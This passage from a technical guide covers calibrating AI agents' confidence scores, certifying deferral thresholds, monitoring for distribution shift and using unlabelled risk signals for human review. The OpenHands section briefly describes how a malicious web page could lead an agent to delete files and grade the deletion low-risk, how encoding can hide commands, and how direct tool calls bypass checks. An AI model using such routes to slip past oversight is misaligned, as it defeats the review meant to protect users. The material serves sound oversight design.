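where the stake $\lambda_t$ depends only on earlier outputs. A correct output makes the account grow and a wrong one makes it shrink. If the true error rate at that threshold is $a$ or higher throughout, the account can't grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches $1/\delta$ is at most $\delta$. An account that does reach this level is therefore evidence that the threshold is safe. The method uses the loosest threshold that has passed and releases nothing until one does.

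With a 20% target and no errors so far, the stake is about 0.31. Each correct output multiplies the account by 1.06, and a wrong one would multiply it by 0.75. If the operator accepts $\delta=10\%$ across the 15 thresholds, each account must reach about 247, which takes roughly 90 correct outputs in a row.

Khosravi and Huo replayed eight question-answering benchmarks as 480 streams, and the error rate among released answers never exceeded the target. In the main comparison, with targets between 5% and 25%, the method released 52.7% of answers on average. A conformal method calibrated once in advance also stayed within the targets, but it released nothing in 26 of 48 combinations of benchmark and target. The proven guarantee is looser than these results, since it allows the error rate to exceed the target by a margin that shrinks as the method releases more answers.

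When the researchers arranged questions in adversarial orders, the method still had no violations, but it released nothing in 9 of 16 settings.

These results are for single answers with a fully reliable checker, and the method needs a verdict on every output, whether released or withheld. An operator who had each verdict before release could block the wrong answers, so the method is most useful when verdicts arrive later. Few agents that take actions have such a checker for whole runs.

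### The least an agent must defer

Before looking for a threshold, a team can calculate whether its target is realistic. Let $m$ be the error rate if the agent handled everything, and $a$ the target for the cases it handles alone. Suppose it handles a share $p$. Errors among those cases can make up at most $ap$ of the total, and the deferred cases can't contain more errors than there are cases, so

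$$m\le ap+(1-p).$$

Rearranging this gives a minimum for the deferred share:

$$1-p\ \ge\ \frac{m-a}{1-a}.$$

Kotte proves that every method must defer some minimum share of runs to meet its target, however good its score or however many labels it has. The example agent fails on 55% of its 200 runs. To keep the failure rate among the runs it doesn't defer to 10%, it must defer at least $(0.55-0.10)/0.90 = 0.5$, or half, of its runs. It reaches this minimum only if all 100 deferred runs would have failed, which leaves 90 successes and 10 failures.

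Half of the example agent's most confident runs fail, so no threshold on its stated confidence meets a 10% error target, and it has to defer everything. The formula gives the deferral rate under perfect ranking. The agent defers more than that because its confidence doesn't separate successes from failures well.

The minimum deferral rate is also high for many real agents. At the success rates that Kaddour and colleagues recorded on SWE-bench Pro, a 10% target error rate would require deferring at least 61% of tasks for GPT-5.2-Codex, 70% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 76% for Gemini 3 Pro. Faulty tests probably inflate those figures somewhat. Only a more capable agent or a looser target can lower the minimum.

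### How often a threshold can be certified

Kotte tried to certify thresholds with 90% confidence for 716 configurations, each combining a model, a dataset, a confidence score and a target between 5% and 20%. The six open models had 3 to 72 billion parameters. The tasks, which again had single outputs, were answering questions, classifying, extracting data and finding names in text.

| Statistical test | Configurations certified |
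|---|---|
| Hoeffding bound, which uses only the average error | 51 (7.1%) |
| Empirical Bernstein bound, which also uses the variance | 72 (10.1%) |
| Betting test, similar to the running accounts above | 80 (11.2%) |

When a threshold was certified, its error rate on the test data never exceeded the target. Over five different splits of the data, only 1 of 409 certificates from the betting test failed.

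Most configurations failed because the models made too many errors. On data extraction, where the average error was 3%, every model size could be certified at a 10% target. Average error on the other datasets ranged from 33% to 80%. At a looser target of 40%, the best test certified 28% of configurations for finding names, 13% for answering questions and 19% for classification.

A low minimum deferral rate didn't guarantee a passing threshold either. The 72-billion-parameter model got 17% of humanities questions wrong, so deferring just 7.8% of them would have met a 10% error target if every deferred answer had been wrong, but no threshold passed. This model had only two scores available, both based on token probabilities, and their average AUROC on these questions across the other models was about 0.54.

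The alternative is to tune a threshold on the calibration data and use it without a certificate. Kotte tested three such heuristics with a 10% target, which they missed in 7.5% to 12.5% of settings. They withheld about 85–87% of outputs on average. The certified thresholds withheld 7.5% on average, but that average excludes configurations that couldn't be certified, so it mostly reflects easier tasks.

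A team that can't certify its target error rate can collect more labels if few errors appear among the accepted cases, look for a score that ranks cases better, or send everything to review until the agent improves. A threshold certified on another task isn't a reliable substitute, since most of Kotte's thresholds missed their target when moved to a different dataset.

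## Checking whether calibration still holds after something changes

The team fits a recalibration map or threshold to the runs it has labelled. If later runs differ from those, an unchanged map or threshold can become wrong. Statisticians call this distribution shift, and the right fix depends on what has shifted. Let $x$ be everything known about a run when the agent states its confidence.

- In covariate shift, some kinds of $x$ become more common, but each kind succeeds as often as before.
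- In label shift, the base rate changes, but confidence is spread over successful runs as it was before, and likewise over failed runs.
- In concept shift, the chance of success changes for the same $x$.

| What changes | Example | What may stop being true |
|---|---|---|
| The model | The provider releases a new version | A given confidence means the same chance of success |
| The tools and prompts | A search index goes out of date | The same, even though the model hasn't changed |
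| The mix of tasks | More tax questions, fewer database repairs | Each kind of task has the same share as in the calibration set |
| The users | New customers write vaguer requests | New tasks come from the same source as the labelled ones |
| The deferral rule | Staff give the agent harder work because a reviewer is there | The tasks and outcomes don't depend on the rule |

A new mix of tasks can break calibration even if the agent behaves exactly as before. Suppose that, among runs rated 90% likely to succeed, 80% of database repairs and 40% of tax questions succeed. If the two are equally common, 60% of these runs succeed, and a calibration map fitted to them turns 90% into 60%. If repairs then fall to a fifth of these runs, only 48% succeed, and the map's estimate is 12 points too high.

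The deferral rule also affects the evidence. It hides how the agent would have done on deferred runs and can change the outcomes of other runs, for example when a reviewer's comment redirects the agent.

### Moving a predictor to a new agent

*EarlyEval* (2026) trains two predictors that stop a benchmark run once its outcome looks nearly certain. One estimates the chance of success from the steps so far and the other estimates the chance of failure, with Platt scaling used to correct both. The paper tested them on agents with an unfamiliar model and on agents with an unfamiliar scaffold, the software that supplies the prompts and tools. On TerminalBench, with a 75% threshold, runs stopped as successes did succeed 72% of the time when the model was unfamiliar, but only 61% of the time when the scaffold was. Predictions of failure remained accurate in both cases, at 85% and 87%. A team that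 keeps its model but rewrites its scaffold therefore has as much reason to check its calibration as one that changes models.

*Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents* (Cao, 2026) examined predictors of the same design on 4,989 SWE-bench Verified runs by ten models. For each model, Cao trained the predictors on the other nine and stopped a run when either predictor reached 95%, which happened in 2,822 runs. On average, the success predictor was 1.9 percentage points too confident and the failure predictor was 10.6 points too confident. Most of the failure predictor's error came from 25 runs by Gemini 3 Pro, to which it gave an average 96% chance of failure even though all of that model's test runs had succeeded. Without those 25 runs, the error would be about 4 points, judging from the published counts.

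Averages can hide differences between models, so Cao also left out two models at a time, trained on the other eight, and compared the errors on the two. Once Cao corrected for each model's base rate, the median difference was 1.8 points for predictions of success and 3.9 for predictions of failure. Both were below the 5-point threshold that Cao had set in advance as a sign of a broad problem.

Two errors stayed large whichever models were in the training data. Predictions of success for GPT-5-mini were about 0.14 too high, and predictions of failure for Claude Opus 4.6 were about 0.11 too high. Before the base-rate correction, the predictor gave 235 of GPT-5-mini's runs an average 97% chance of success, but 78% of them succeeded.

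The GPT-5-mini result is more precise, with a 95% interval of 0.117 to 0.159. The Opus result is based on about 40 runs and has an interval of 0.051 to 0.149. Cao picked these two out of 20 combinations because their errors were large, then tested them further on the same runs, so both figures are probably somewhat too high.

A second test, on TerminalBench, was inconclusive. The success predictor never reached 95% on a GPT-5-mini run. For Opus 4.6, the failure predictor stopped 45 runs and was 0.06 too confident, with an interval from −0.11 to 0.26. These results show that good average calibration doesn't guarantee good calibration for a particular agent, but they don't show that predictors generally fail on new agents. Cao recommends checking each new agent directly before relying on early stops.

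### Repairs and what they need

| Repair | What must still hold | What the team needs |
|---|---|---|
| Correct the base rate | Confidence is spread as before within successes and within failures | The new base rate |
| Reweight old cases | Each kind of run succeeds as often as before | The new mix, and old labels for every kind of run |
| Adapt the threshold | Nothing, if only the long-run average matters | Prompt outcomes for all cases the agent handles alone |
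| Refit | Future runs resemble the newly labelled ones | Fresh labels |

#### Correcting for a new base rate

By Bayes' rule, the odds of success at a given confidence equal the base-rate odds multiplied by a factor that depends on how common that confidence is among successes and among failures. Under label shift, this factor stays the same. If the base rate moves from $\pi$ to $\pi'$, a calibrated probability $q$ therefore becomes $q'$, where

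$$\frac{q'}{1-q'}=\frac{q}{1-q}\cdot\frac{\pi'/(1-\pi')}{\pi/(1-\pi)} .$$

The example agent's most confident runs had a calibrated probability of 50% at a base rate of 45%. If the base rate falls to 20%, the base-rate odds fall from 0.82 to 0.25. The odds for these runs fall in the same proportion, from 1 to 0.31, which is a probability of about 23%. The calibrated figures of 40% and 30% become 17% and 12%. With Platt scaling, this adjustment lowers the intercept by 1.19 and leaves the slope unchanged.

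The team still has to find the new base rate. Estimating a rate near 20% to within 5 points takes about 250 randomly chosen runs with labels. In theory, the team could also infer the new rate without labels, from changes in how often the agent states each confidence. But the example agent's confidence discriminates so poorly that if the base rate fell from 45% to 20%, the share of its runs rated 90% would only fall from 60% to 57%, which few teams would notice.

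In Cao's audit, the correction used each model's true base rate but still left an error of 14.2 points for GPT-5-mini, down from 18.6. The failure predictor's overall error fell from 10.6 to 4.2 points, but nearly all of that reduction came from the 25 Gemini 3 Pro runs. For the other nine models, the published figures imply an average error of between 4 and 5 points both before and after the correction.

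#### Reweighting old cases

If the mix of tasks has changed, the team can weight each old labelled run by the current share of its task type divided by that type's old share. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, note that this requires that the relation between inputs and outcomes hasn't changed and that the weights are known or estimated very accurately. Feng and colleagues estimate their weights from how often each phone app appears in unlabelled usage data, and cap them so that a few cases can't dominate.

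Reweighting uses up labels. Opoku and Banahene (2026), in *ToolChain-CRC*, weight past runs by their similarity to current ones and report an effective sample size,

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2},$$

where $w_i$ is the weight of run $i$. Suppose 180 of 200 labelled runs were database repairs and 20 were tax questions, and the two are now equally common. Each repair gets a weight of 0.56 and each tax question a weight of 5, so the 200 runs are worth only 72. A threshold based on them depends heavily on 20 tax questions. If the old data had contained no tax questions at all, no set of weights could have supplied the missing information.

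#### Adapting the threshold as outcomes arrive

Gibbs and Candès proposed adaptive conformal inference for data that keep changing. Their rule becomes stricter after an error and slightly looser after anything else. Applied directly to an agent that acts alone when its risk score is at or below $\tau_t$, it is

$$\tau_{t+1}=\tau_t+\gamma(a-h_t),$$

where $a$ is the target rate of harm, $\gamma$ is the step size, and $h_t$ is 1 if the agent acted alone and did harm, and 0 otherwise. With a 5% target and a step size of 0.01, each harmful action lowers the threshold by 0.0095 and every other case raises it by 0.0005, so 19 harmless cases cancel one harmful one.

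If the threshold falls below zero, the agent defers everything until it recovers. The threshold can therefore never fall below $-\gamma$, and adding up the changes over $T$ cases gives

$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}h_t\le a+\frac{\tau_1+\gamma}{\gamma T}.$$

This guarantee holds for any sequence of cases but is weak at first. With a starting threshold of 0.9, it allows a harm rate of up to 14.1% over the first 1,000 cases and 5.9% over the first 10,000. It limits harm as a share of all cases, including deferred ones. With a larger step size, the threshold adapts faster but swings between too strict and too loose.

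The original tests used daily stock volatility, with prediction intervals meant to contain the true value 90% of the time. For Fannie Mae, coverage fell well below 90% during the 2008 financial crisis with a fixed error setting, but stayed near 90% over two-year windows with the adaptive method. Daily prices suit the adaptive method because each outcome arrives the next day. If an agent's mistakes take a month to surface, it could keep doing damage for that month before the threshold adjusts.

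Kotte tested fixed and adaptive thresholds on language models moved to new data, for example from news articles to social media posts. With a 10% error target, the fixed threshold missed the target on 14 of 16 moves, and so did the adaptive one at each of seven step sizes. The thresholds met the target only when they withheld all or nearly all outputs. The models got between 40% and 84% of the new cases wrong, so even if they had ranked their outputs perfectly by risk of error, they would have had to defer at least 33% to 82% of cases to meet the target.

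The result for fixed thresholds is good evidence against reusing a threshold on harder data. The adaptive result is much less informative, because the update rule printed in the paper has the wrong sign. The system releases an answer when its confidence is above the threshold, but the rule lowers the threshold after errors, which releases more answers. This would tend to make the system release everything or nothing. Eight of the 16 adaptive runs withheld at most 10% of outputs and four withheld more than 90%, which fits that pattern.

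A method much like Khosravi and Huo's, which also learned the outcomes of withheld answers, never missed the target on these moves. Kotte argues that no method can guarantee the target under arbitrary change if it sees outcomes only for the answers it releases. In the proof, an adversary makes the first released answer wrong. That would also defeat a method that sees every outcome, so the proof doesn't show that the extra outcomes help. They are still useful in practice, because a team that never learns how the agent would have done on deferred runs can't tell when the agent has become good enough to handle them.

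#### Refitting on new labels

Refitting is the most general repair because it also handles concept shift. *Abstention Spends Its Budget on Local Label Variance More Than on Novelty* (2026) compares two sets of calibration data for a model that predicts how readily molecules dissolve in fat, with intervals meant to contain the true value 90% of the time. When calibrated on familiar types of molecule, the intervals contained the true value for 84.1% of molecules of new types. Changing only the calibration data, to molecules of new types, raised this to 90.4%.

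A team that can't get new labels might use a general calibrator like the one Zhang and colleagues tried on GAIA, but the team would have no way to check the result.

### A monitoring routine

#### What to log

For every run, the team should record:

- the versions of the model, prompts, tools and grader
- the raw confidence, the corrected probability and the threshold in force
- the type of task and the customer
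- whether the agent or a person finished the work
- the chance that the run had of an audit, and the outcome if someone checked it

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) advises recording the threshold and grader version with each reviewed sample, so the team can trace a change in error rates to its cause. It also describes an annotation tool that gave a confidence of 1.0 to every label imported from older files. When a label has no confidence value, the log should leave that field blank. Opoku and Banahene score retrieval, tool use and the final answer separately, which helps locate a fault when the answer still looks fine.

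#### What to label

The team needs two samples. The first is a fixed set of tasks with known answers, which the team re-runs in a sandbox before each update. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends this whenever the provider, model version, numerical precision or sampling settings change, and says to pause or roll back if reliability drops materially. A fixed set can't reveal a change in users or tasks, so the second sample is a random selection of live runs to audit, plus extra runs near the threshold.

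*Cost-Aware Speculative Execution for LLM-Agent Workflows* (2026) suggests auditing 1% by default. For an agent with 1,000 runs a week, that gives ten labels a week, so collecting the 100 labels that the next check uses could take ten weeks. A small team should choose the number of labels first and calculate the percentage from that.

#### Which alarm to set

A simple alarm compares the number of successes with the number that the corrected probabilities predict:

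$$z=\frac{\sum_i (y_i-q_i)}{\sqrt{\sum_i q_i(1-q_i)}},$$

where $q_i$ is the corrected probability for audited run $i$ and $y_i$ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The team investigates if $z$ is −2 or lower. For 100 independent runs with a corrected probability of 90%, that means 16 or more failures instead of the expected 10.

| True failure rate | Chance of an alarm |
|---|---|
| 10% (no change) | 4% |
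| 15% | 43% |
| 20% | 87% |

With a fresh sample every week, this check gives about two false alarms a year. Cao's results are a reason to run it separately for each model and type of task, but ten such checks have a 34% chance of at least one false alarm. Labelling a second sample before acting on an alarm removes most false alarms.

A group can be calibrated even when its errors follow a predictable pattern. *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?* (2026) gives the example of a model that assigns 80% confidence to every answer and gets 80% right, but makes all its errors by confusing minutes with hours. The team should therefore read the failures as well as count them.

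A team can get earlier warning, without labels, by monitoring an agent's average confidence, the length of its runs or how often it defers. However, these figures can change while calibration holds, or stay the same while it fails. The team also has to set the alarm threshold using the same sample sizes it will use later, because smaller samples are noisier. *Recursive Governance* (2026) compares an agent's recent reasoning with 500 reference samples. If the team sets the threshold by comparing two halves of the reference set, then applies it to windows of only 100 recent samples, an unchanged agent triggers the alarm about 90% of the time instead of the intended 5%.

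A long window can also dilute a recent change. *Counting Moves, Weighing Voices* (2026) measured how far several models' error patterns moved between two labelled periods after some models turned adversarial. When the change affected a tenth of the second period, the drift was 0.036, barely above the 0.033 expected from noise. When it affected a fifth, the drift was 0.074. After a known update, the team should start a new window instead of averaging across the change.

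#### When to treat the score as uncalibrated again

Some events should end the old calibration without waiting for an alarm:

- a new model, or a substantial change to the prompts, tools or way of asking for confidence
- a new definition of success or a new grader
- a type of task or group of users with no labelled runs
- a change to the deferral rule that affects which tasks the agent gets or how it works

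If a second sample confirms an alarm, or reweighting leaves too few effective labels to support the threshold, the team should return to reviewing every run where a failure would be serious. It should also label new runs, refit the calibration map and test it on runs left out of the fit. Until the map passes that test, the team can still use the score to decide which runs to review first, but it shouldn't rely on the old threshold to let the agent act alone.

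## Using risk signals when there are no labelled outcomes

A team with a new agent is in much the same position as one whose calibration is out of date. Both have risk scores but no current outcomes to check them against. They can still use the scores to help decide what to review, but they need labelled outcomes to estimate how often the agent is wrong.

### What the team can't know

Without labels, a team can't measure a threshold's error rate. In the 200-run example, a threshold of 0.8 accepts the 120 runs rated 90%, but the team couldn't tell whether 12, 60 or all of them had failed. Even with labelled data, thresholds that Kotte tuned but didn't certify missed a 10% error target in up to an eighth of settings.

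The team also cannot compare scores from different models or prompts. Before starting Kaddour and colleagues' coding tasks, Gemini 3 Pro estimated its chance of success at 99% on average and Claude Opus 4.5 at 64%, although Claude succeeded slightly more often. A shared threshold of 80% would have sent far more of Claude's work to review. Changing the prompt can also shift the scores, as the instruction to look for bugs did in the same study. If the agent itself decides when to defer, changing the model also changes the implicit threshold.

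Expected losses calculated from uncalibrated risk grades are also unreliable. Suppose an agent grades the risk of deleting a database at 3 out of 10 and the risk of sending an email at 7 out of 10. A mistake would cost 10,000 for the database and 100 for the email. Treating the grades as probabilities gives expected losses of 3,000 and 70, so the deletion looks much worse. But if the true probabilities of a mistake are 0.1% and 20%, the expected losses are 10 and 20, and the email is worse.

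Without labelled outcomes, even the ranking of cases by risk is an assumption. In Lin and colleagues' household tasks, Llama-3.1-8B's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.293, so it tended to be higher on runs that failed. Reviewing the least confident runs would have caught fewer failures than reviewing runs at random.

### Scores that measure something else

A number between 0 and 1 may not estimate the chance of success. In *Context Assembly as the Controlled Variable*, Paul (2026) studied a controller that sets up each task for a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, by choosing one of 729 combinations of settings such as prompt style, planning policy and number of steps. Paul treated the probability the controller gave its chosen combination as its confidence, and compared this with whether the task succeeded.

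Over 240 tasks, average confidence was 0.0014 for both learning methods, while the tasks succeeded 64% of the time with one and 58% with the other. The ECE was 0.607. Confidence was this low because a controller that has not yet learned to prefer any combination gives each one a probability of about 1/729, or 0.0014. That probability relates to the choice of setup and provides almost no information about the task. A rule that deferred whenever confidence was below 50% would have deferred almost every task.

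Paul suggests rescaling the score or using the gap in estimated value between the two best combinations, but tested neither. The experiment covered only one model and one kind of task, but the same mistake is easy to make elsewhere. Many systems produce a probability for some internal choice, and a developer who needs a confidence score may use that number because it is available.

### Steadier decisions and correct ones

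Some researchers avoid the need for labels by measuring something other than correctness. *Stable Decision Routing in Agentic Financial AI via Self-Reported Uncertainty Signals* (ICLR 2026) used a language model's own statement of its uncertainty to decide which credit applications a person should review. The test altered 300 synthetic applications in four ways, from weak changes to adversarial ones, and measured how often the decision changed, called the flip rate. With a threshold of 0.5, the method's flip rate was 69% lower than that of simple rules that sent a similar share of applications to review.

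A low flip rate is desirable, since a lender shouldn't treat an applicant differently because of a trivial change in wording. But it doesn't show that the decisions are correct, because a system that approves every application also has a flip rate of zero. The experiment had no correct answers to compare with, so it can't show whether the method sent the incorrect decisions to review. The paper describes its goal as a controllable handoff to people, not calibration.

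Other evidence suggests that consistency is a poor guide to accuracy, since an agent can repeat the same mistake every time. In *Replayable Financial Agents*, Khatchadourian (2026) ran seven models more than 4,700 times on three sets of financial tasks, with the randomness setting at zero, and found no detectable correlation between how consistently an agent reached the same decision and how often it was right.

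Whether stated confidence works also depends on the task. In a small test of 2,004 decisions by Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, it was a meaningful guide on structured question answering but of little value on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repairs. This may not hold for other technical work, since Li and colleagues measured AUROCs of up to 0.87 for confidence at the end of command-line tasks. Still, good results on questions are weak grounds for trusting a score on actions. *A benchmark for whether ai agent actions can be gated*, posted on Manifund, seeks funding to test whether gating on confidence works for actions. Its proposer maintains Lelu, a tool that gates agents this way.

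### Whether the right order is enough

A common defence of uncalibrated scores is that deciding when to defer only requires ranking runs in the right order. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) takes this view and presents READY, a framework for finding the cheapest way to combine an agent with human review while meeting a reliability target. A threshold rule accepts runs that score above the threshold, so halving both the scores and the threshold leaves every decision the same. Calibration is therefore unnecessary unless someone reads the score as a probability.

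Chatrath and colleagues tested the framework on 750 clinical audits. In each one, an agent searched a patient's record to answer a question, such as whether the patient had developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan, and stated its confidence. They used half the cases to choose a threshold for each of 16 agents and the other half to test it. The target was for at least 76% of cases to end correctly, assuming that human reviewers get 90% of their cases right. An agent passed if the 95% lower bound on its result was above the target.

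| Model | Accuracy without review | AUROC of stated confidence | Cases sent to review | Met the target? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.5% | 0.681 | 29.6% | Yes |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.8% | 0.601 | 39.2% | Yes |
| GLM-5.2 | 75.7% | 0.652 | 10.9% | No |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.9% | 0.563 | 100% | Only by reviewing everything |

Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 were almost equally accurate, but Sonnet 5 needed much less review because its confidence ranked its answers better. The thresholds were set to reach 81% on the first half of the cases, to allow for luck. If cases had been chosen for review at random, reaching 81% would have required reviewing about 48% of them with either model. Using Sonnet 5's confidence instead reduced the share of cases reviewed by about 19 percentage points, and using GPT-5.4's reduced it by about 8. An uncalibrated score can therefore reduce review even when its AUROC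 is modest.

These savings depended on labelled outcomes, however. Chatrath and colleagues formally assume that the ordering is correct, then check it against outcomes. They needed 375 labelled cases to choose each threshold and 375 more to test it. Only 46% of the thresholds chosen without the five-point safety margin passed on the second 375 cases, compared with 95% of those chosen with it. A team that picks 0.8 because it sounds cautious has not used outcomes to choose or test its threshold.

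Doku (2026), in *The Confidence Gate Theorem*, states exactly what the ordering must satisfy. Let $A(t)$ be the success rate among runs with a score of at least $t$. If a team raises the threshold from $t_1$ to $t_2$, the old success rate is a weighted average of two groups:

$$A(t_1)=w\,A(t_2)+(1-w)\,A_{\text{between}},$$

where $w$ is the share of the accepted runs that remain accepted and $A_{\text{between}}$ is the success rate of the runs that the higher threshold newly defers. Raising the threshold helps only if the newly deferred runs are worse than the ones that remain. Doku calls a band of scores that breaks this condition an inversion zone.

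Suppose that, in the 200-run example, 36 of the 60 runs rated 70% had succeeded instead of 24. A threshold of 0.7 would accept 180 runs, and 96 of them (53%) would succeed. Raising the threshold to 0.9 would leave 120 accepted runs, with a success rate of 50%. The team would review 60 more runs and have a higher error rate among those it accepted, and it could not detect this from the scores alone.

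Doku found such reversals in a film recommendation system tested on later data than it was built on. When the system's confidence depended on how many ratings it had, raising the threshold made results worse as often as abstaining at random did. A system with many old ratings looks well informed even if viewers' tastes have since changed. Measures that accounted for the age of the data, or for disagreement between several models, had fewer reversals but still had some. Recommending films is very different from running an agent, but a search agent with an outdated index could fail in the same way. Deferring can work without calibration, but confirming that it works requires labelled outcomes. Doku advises checking how the signal orders cases against held-out outcomes before using a threshold, as Chatrath and colleagues do.

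### Agents that grade their own actions

Software for running agents already relies on unlabelled scores. OpenHands, a toolkit for building software agents, can let the model grade the risk of each action and ask the user to approve the high grades. OpenHands' *Security* documentation describes the process:

1. The toolkit adds a required field for security risk to every tool that can do more than read.
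2. When the model writes a tool call, it fills in this field along with the command.
3. The toolkit reads the grade from the call, without asking a model a second time.
4. A confirmation policy compares the grade with a threshold and either runs the action or waits for the user.

| Grade | Meaning | Default treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Reads without changing anything, such as listing a folder | Runs |
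| Medium | Changes user data, such as editing a file or calling an outside service | Runs |
| High | Dangerous operations, such as deleting files or running system commands | Waits for approval |
| Unknown | Unclear or not analysed | Waits for approval |

The definitions describe kinds of action rather than chances of harm. In the documentation's example, the model gives a high grade to deleting a temporary cache, which is usually harmless. Grades based on the kind of action are easier to check than a percentage, because a person can see whether a command deletes something. But a call to an outside service counts as medium, so a payment sent that way could go through without approval at the default setting.

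The weakness of this method is that the model grades its own actions. A malicious web page that gets an agent to delete files might also get it to grade the deletion as low-risk. OpenHands' user guide, *Security & Action Confirmation*, warns that others can manipulate the model and that encoding tricks can hide a dangerous command from it. The guide also lists a separate grading model as a feature, which doesn't match the process above, so a team should check which model supplies the grade in its own setup.

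OpenHands therefore offers fixed checks that don't use a model. One looks for known dangerous patterns in commands, and another applies rules to combinations, such as downloading code and immediately running it. A third component combines the results and keeps the highest grade, so an action that the model grades low still needs approval if a rule grades it high. By default, a grade of unknown from one check doesn't hold up an action that another check has graded, but developers can change this. Code that calls a tool directly, outside the agent's conversation, bypasses all the checks.

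### Uses that don't need a probability

#### Ranking cases for a fixed review budget

If reviewers can look at only 80 of 200 runs, the team has to choose which 80, and it is reasonable to use a score that might help. The table shows what reviewers would find in the example under different ways of choosing.

| Which 80 runs the team reviews | Failures found, of 110 | Failures missed |
|---|---|---|
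| The 80 with the lowest confidence | 50 | 60 |
| 80 at random | 44 on average | 66 |
| 80 of those with the highest confidence | 40 on average | 70 |
| 80 that all fail (perfect ranking) | 80 | 30 |

Using the score, the team finds six more failures than it would by choosing runs at random, a small gain with no extra reviewing time. A useless ranking would have left the team no worse off than a random choice, and only a reversed one would have done harm. The other 120 runs could still contain failures.

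The team can also use some of its reviews to check whether the ranking works. Suppose it reviews the 60 least confident runs and 20 picked at random from the remaining 140. It would find about 48 failures instead of 50, but it would also have a fair sample of the 140, most of which it would otherwise never check. About 10 of those 20 would fail, which gives a 95% interval of 27% to 73% for the failure rate among the 140. The agent's stated confidence on those runs implies a failure rate of 13%, so the team would learn that the agent is badly overconfident.

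Tied scores limit this method. In Chatrath and colleagues' tests, Gemini models stated 100% confidence on up to 73% of cases. At that rate, a team able to review 40% of cases could use the score to select only 27%, and would have to pick the other 13% at random from the tied cases.

#### Coarse grades

A grade of low, medium or high is not a frequency estimate, so people are less likely to use it to calculate an expected loss or compare it with another model's percentage. Each grade should have a written definition, as in OpenHands, because otherwise the model's threshold for "high" may change with the prompt.

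Converting a number to a grade also loses information. Gemini 3.1 Pro stated only five different confidence values in the clinical audits, and READY found no usable threshold for it other than reviewing everything. It is better to show people the grade and log the original number, which can be used for calibration later.

#### Fixed rules for actions that nobody can undo

Some actions, such as deleting the only copy of a database or paying an unfamiliar account, should need approval whatever the risk score, even when the agent is certain. When an error would be a hundred times as bad as the delay and effort of a review, skipping the review can be justified only by hundreds of labelled runs, not by a score that hasn't been checked against outcomes.

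The rule should be part of the software that passes commands to the tools. If it is only an instruction in the prompt, the agent can misread it or an attacker can persuade the agent to ignore it. The rule should also identify actions by their effect where possible, because a rule that matches one deletion command will miss a script that deletes the same files in another way.

#### Disagreement between signals

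Disagreement between two signals about an action is a good reason to review the action. The signals should draw on different evidence, because two prompts to the same model are likely to miss the same problems. Suitable pairs include a model's grade and a fixed rule, or stated confidence and the result of a test.

Agreement among signals deserves less trust. *Epistemic Accountability for Agentic Financial AI* warns that several weak signals can add up to false confidence. Suppose three signals each give a 70% chance of success, starting from even odds. If they were independent, their combined odds would be $(0.7/0.3)^3$, or 12.7 to 1, a probability of 93%. If all three repeat the same evidence, the probability is still 70%. A team without labels can't tell how independent its signals are. The paper proposes a conservative rule, taking the lowest confidence among the signals, which is 70%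 here. OpenHands does the equivalent by keeping the highest risk.

This caution adds to the reviewing work. If three checks each flag 5% of actions, together they can flag up to 15%.

#### Cautious defaults

A missing or unreadable score should lead to review. In Chatrath and colleagues' study, eight of the 12,000 runs had no stated confidence, and the system scored them zero so that they would go to a person first. *FinVeriQA* (2026), a system that answers financial questions, treats any classifier reply other than three permitted labels as "uncertain, needs review". OpenHands' example code rejects an action if the request for approval goes unanswered.

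A developer can easily write the opposite default by accident. OpenHands' sample custom check looks for a few dangerous commands and grades everything else as low risk. This is fine for a demonstration, but in real use it would let through every dangerous command the developer hadn't thought of.

### Calibrating without labels

Several methods are designed to calibrate a model or estimate its accuracy without labelled outcomes, and all of them replace the labels with an assumption. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) proves that some assumption is unavoidable. Without limits on how new cases may differ from old ones, nobody can work out a model's accuracy on the new cases from unlabelled data, and no single method works for every kind of change.

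Some methods, such as reweighting, use old labels instead of new ones. They usually assume that only the mix of cases has changed, as *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes. *Evaluating multiple models using labeled and unlabeled data* (2025) lists other assumptions in use, including that the base rate is known or that the classifier is already calibrated on the new data. A team with a new agent usually has no grounds for making any of these assumptions.

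#### Trusting the model's judgement of its own answer

*Self-Calibrating Language Models via Test-Time Discriminative Distillation* (2026) is based on the idea that judging an answer is easier than producing one. The method prompts a model to judge whether its own answer is correct and measures the probability of the word "True". It then uses that probability to train the model, during use, to give better confidence estimates. On four small models, this reduced expected calibration error (ECE) by 56–78%.

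The method assumes that the probability of "True" is better calibrated than the model's stated confidence, which isn't always the case. In *BaseCal*, Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured both for three models on five question sets, and the probability of "True" had the lower ECE in only 2 of the 15 comparisons. Differences in models and prompts may explain the conflict, but a team without labels couldn't tell which result applied to its agent.

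#### Borrowing calibration from another model

BaseCal instead assumes that a base model, which developers have trained to predict text but not yet to follow instructions, is better calibrated than the finished model. Tan, Yang and colleagues found that it was. Their method runs the finished model's answer through the base model and uses the average of the probabilities that the base model gives to the answer's tokens as the confidence. Another version needs less compute and learns to imitate the base model's internal activations.

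The results below compare the ECE of the main version, the finished model's own token probabilities, and temperature scaling, which does use labels.

| Model and question set | Uncorrected | BaseCal, no labels | Temperature scaling, with labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, TriviaQA | 0.173 | 0.031 | 0.023 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Natural Questions | 0.453 | 0.246 | 0.046 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, SQuAD | 0.526 | 0.296 | 0.091 |
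| Qwen2.5-7B, MMLU | 0.257 | 0.039 | 0.226 |

BaseCal always improved on the uncorrected scores and sometimes beat the labelled method, but the labelled method had the lower ECE in 12 of the 15 comparisons. The larger problem is that BaseCal's calibration could be excellent or poor, and a team would need labels to find out which it had. The method also requires access to the base model, which rules out most closed models, and the tests covered single answers rather than runs with tools.

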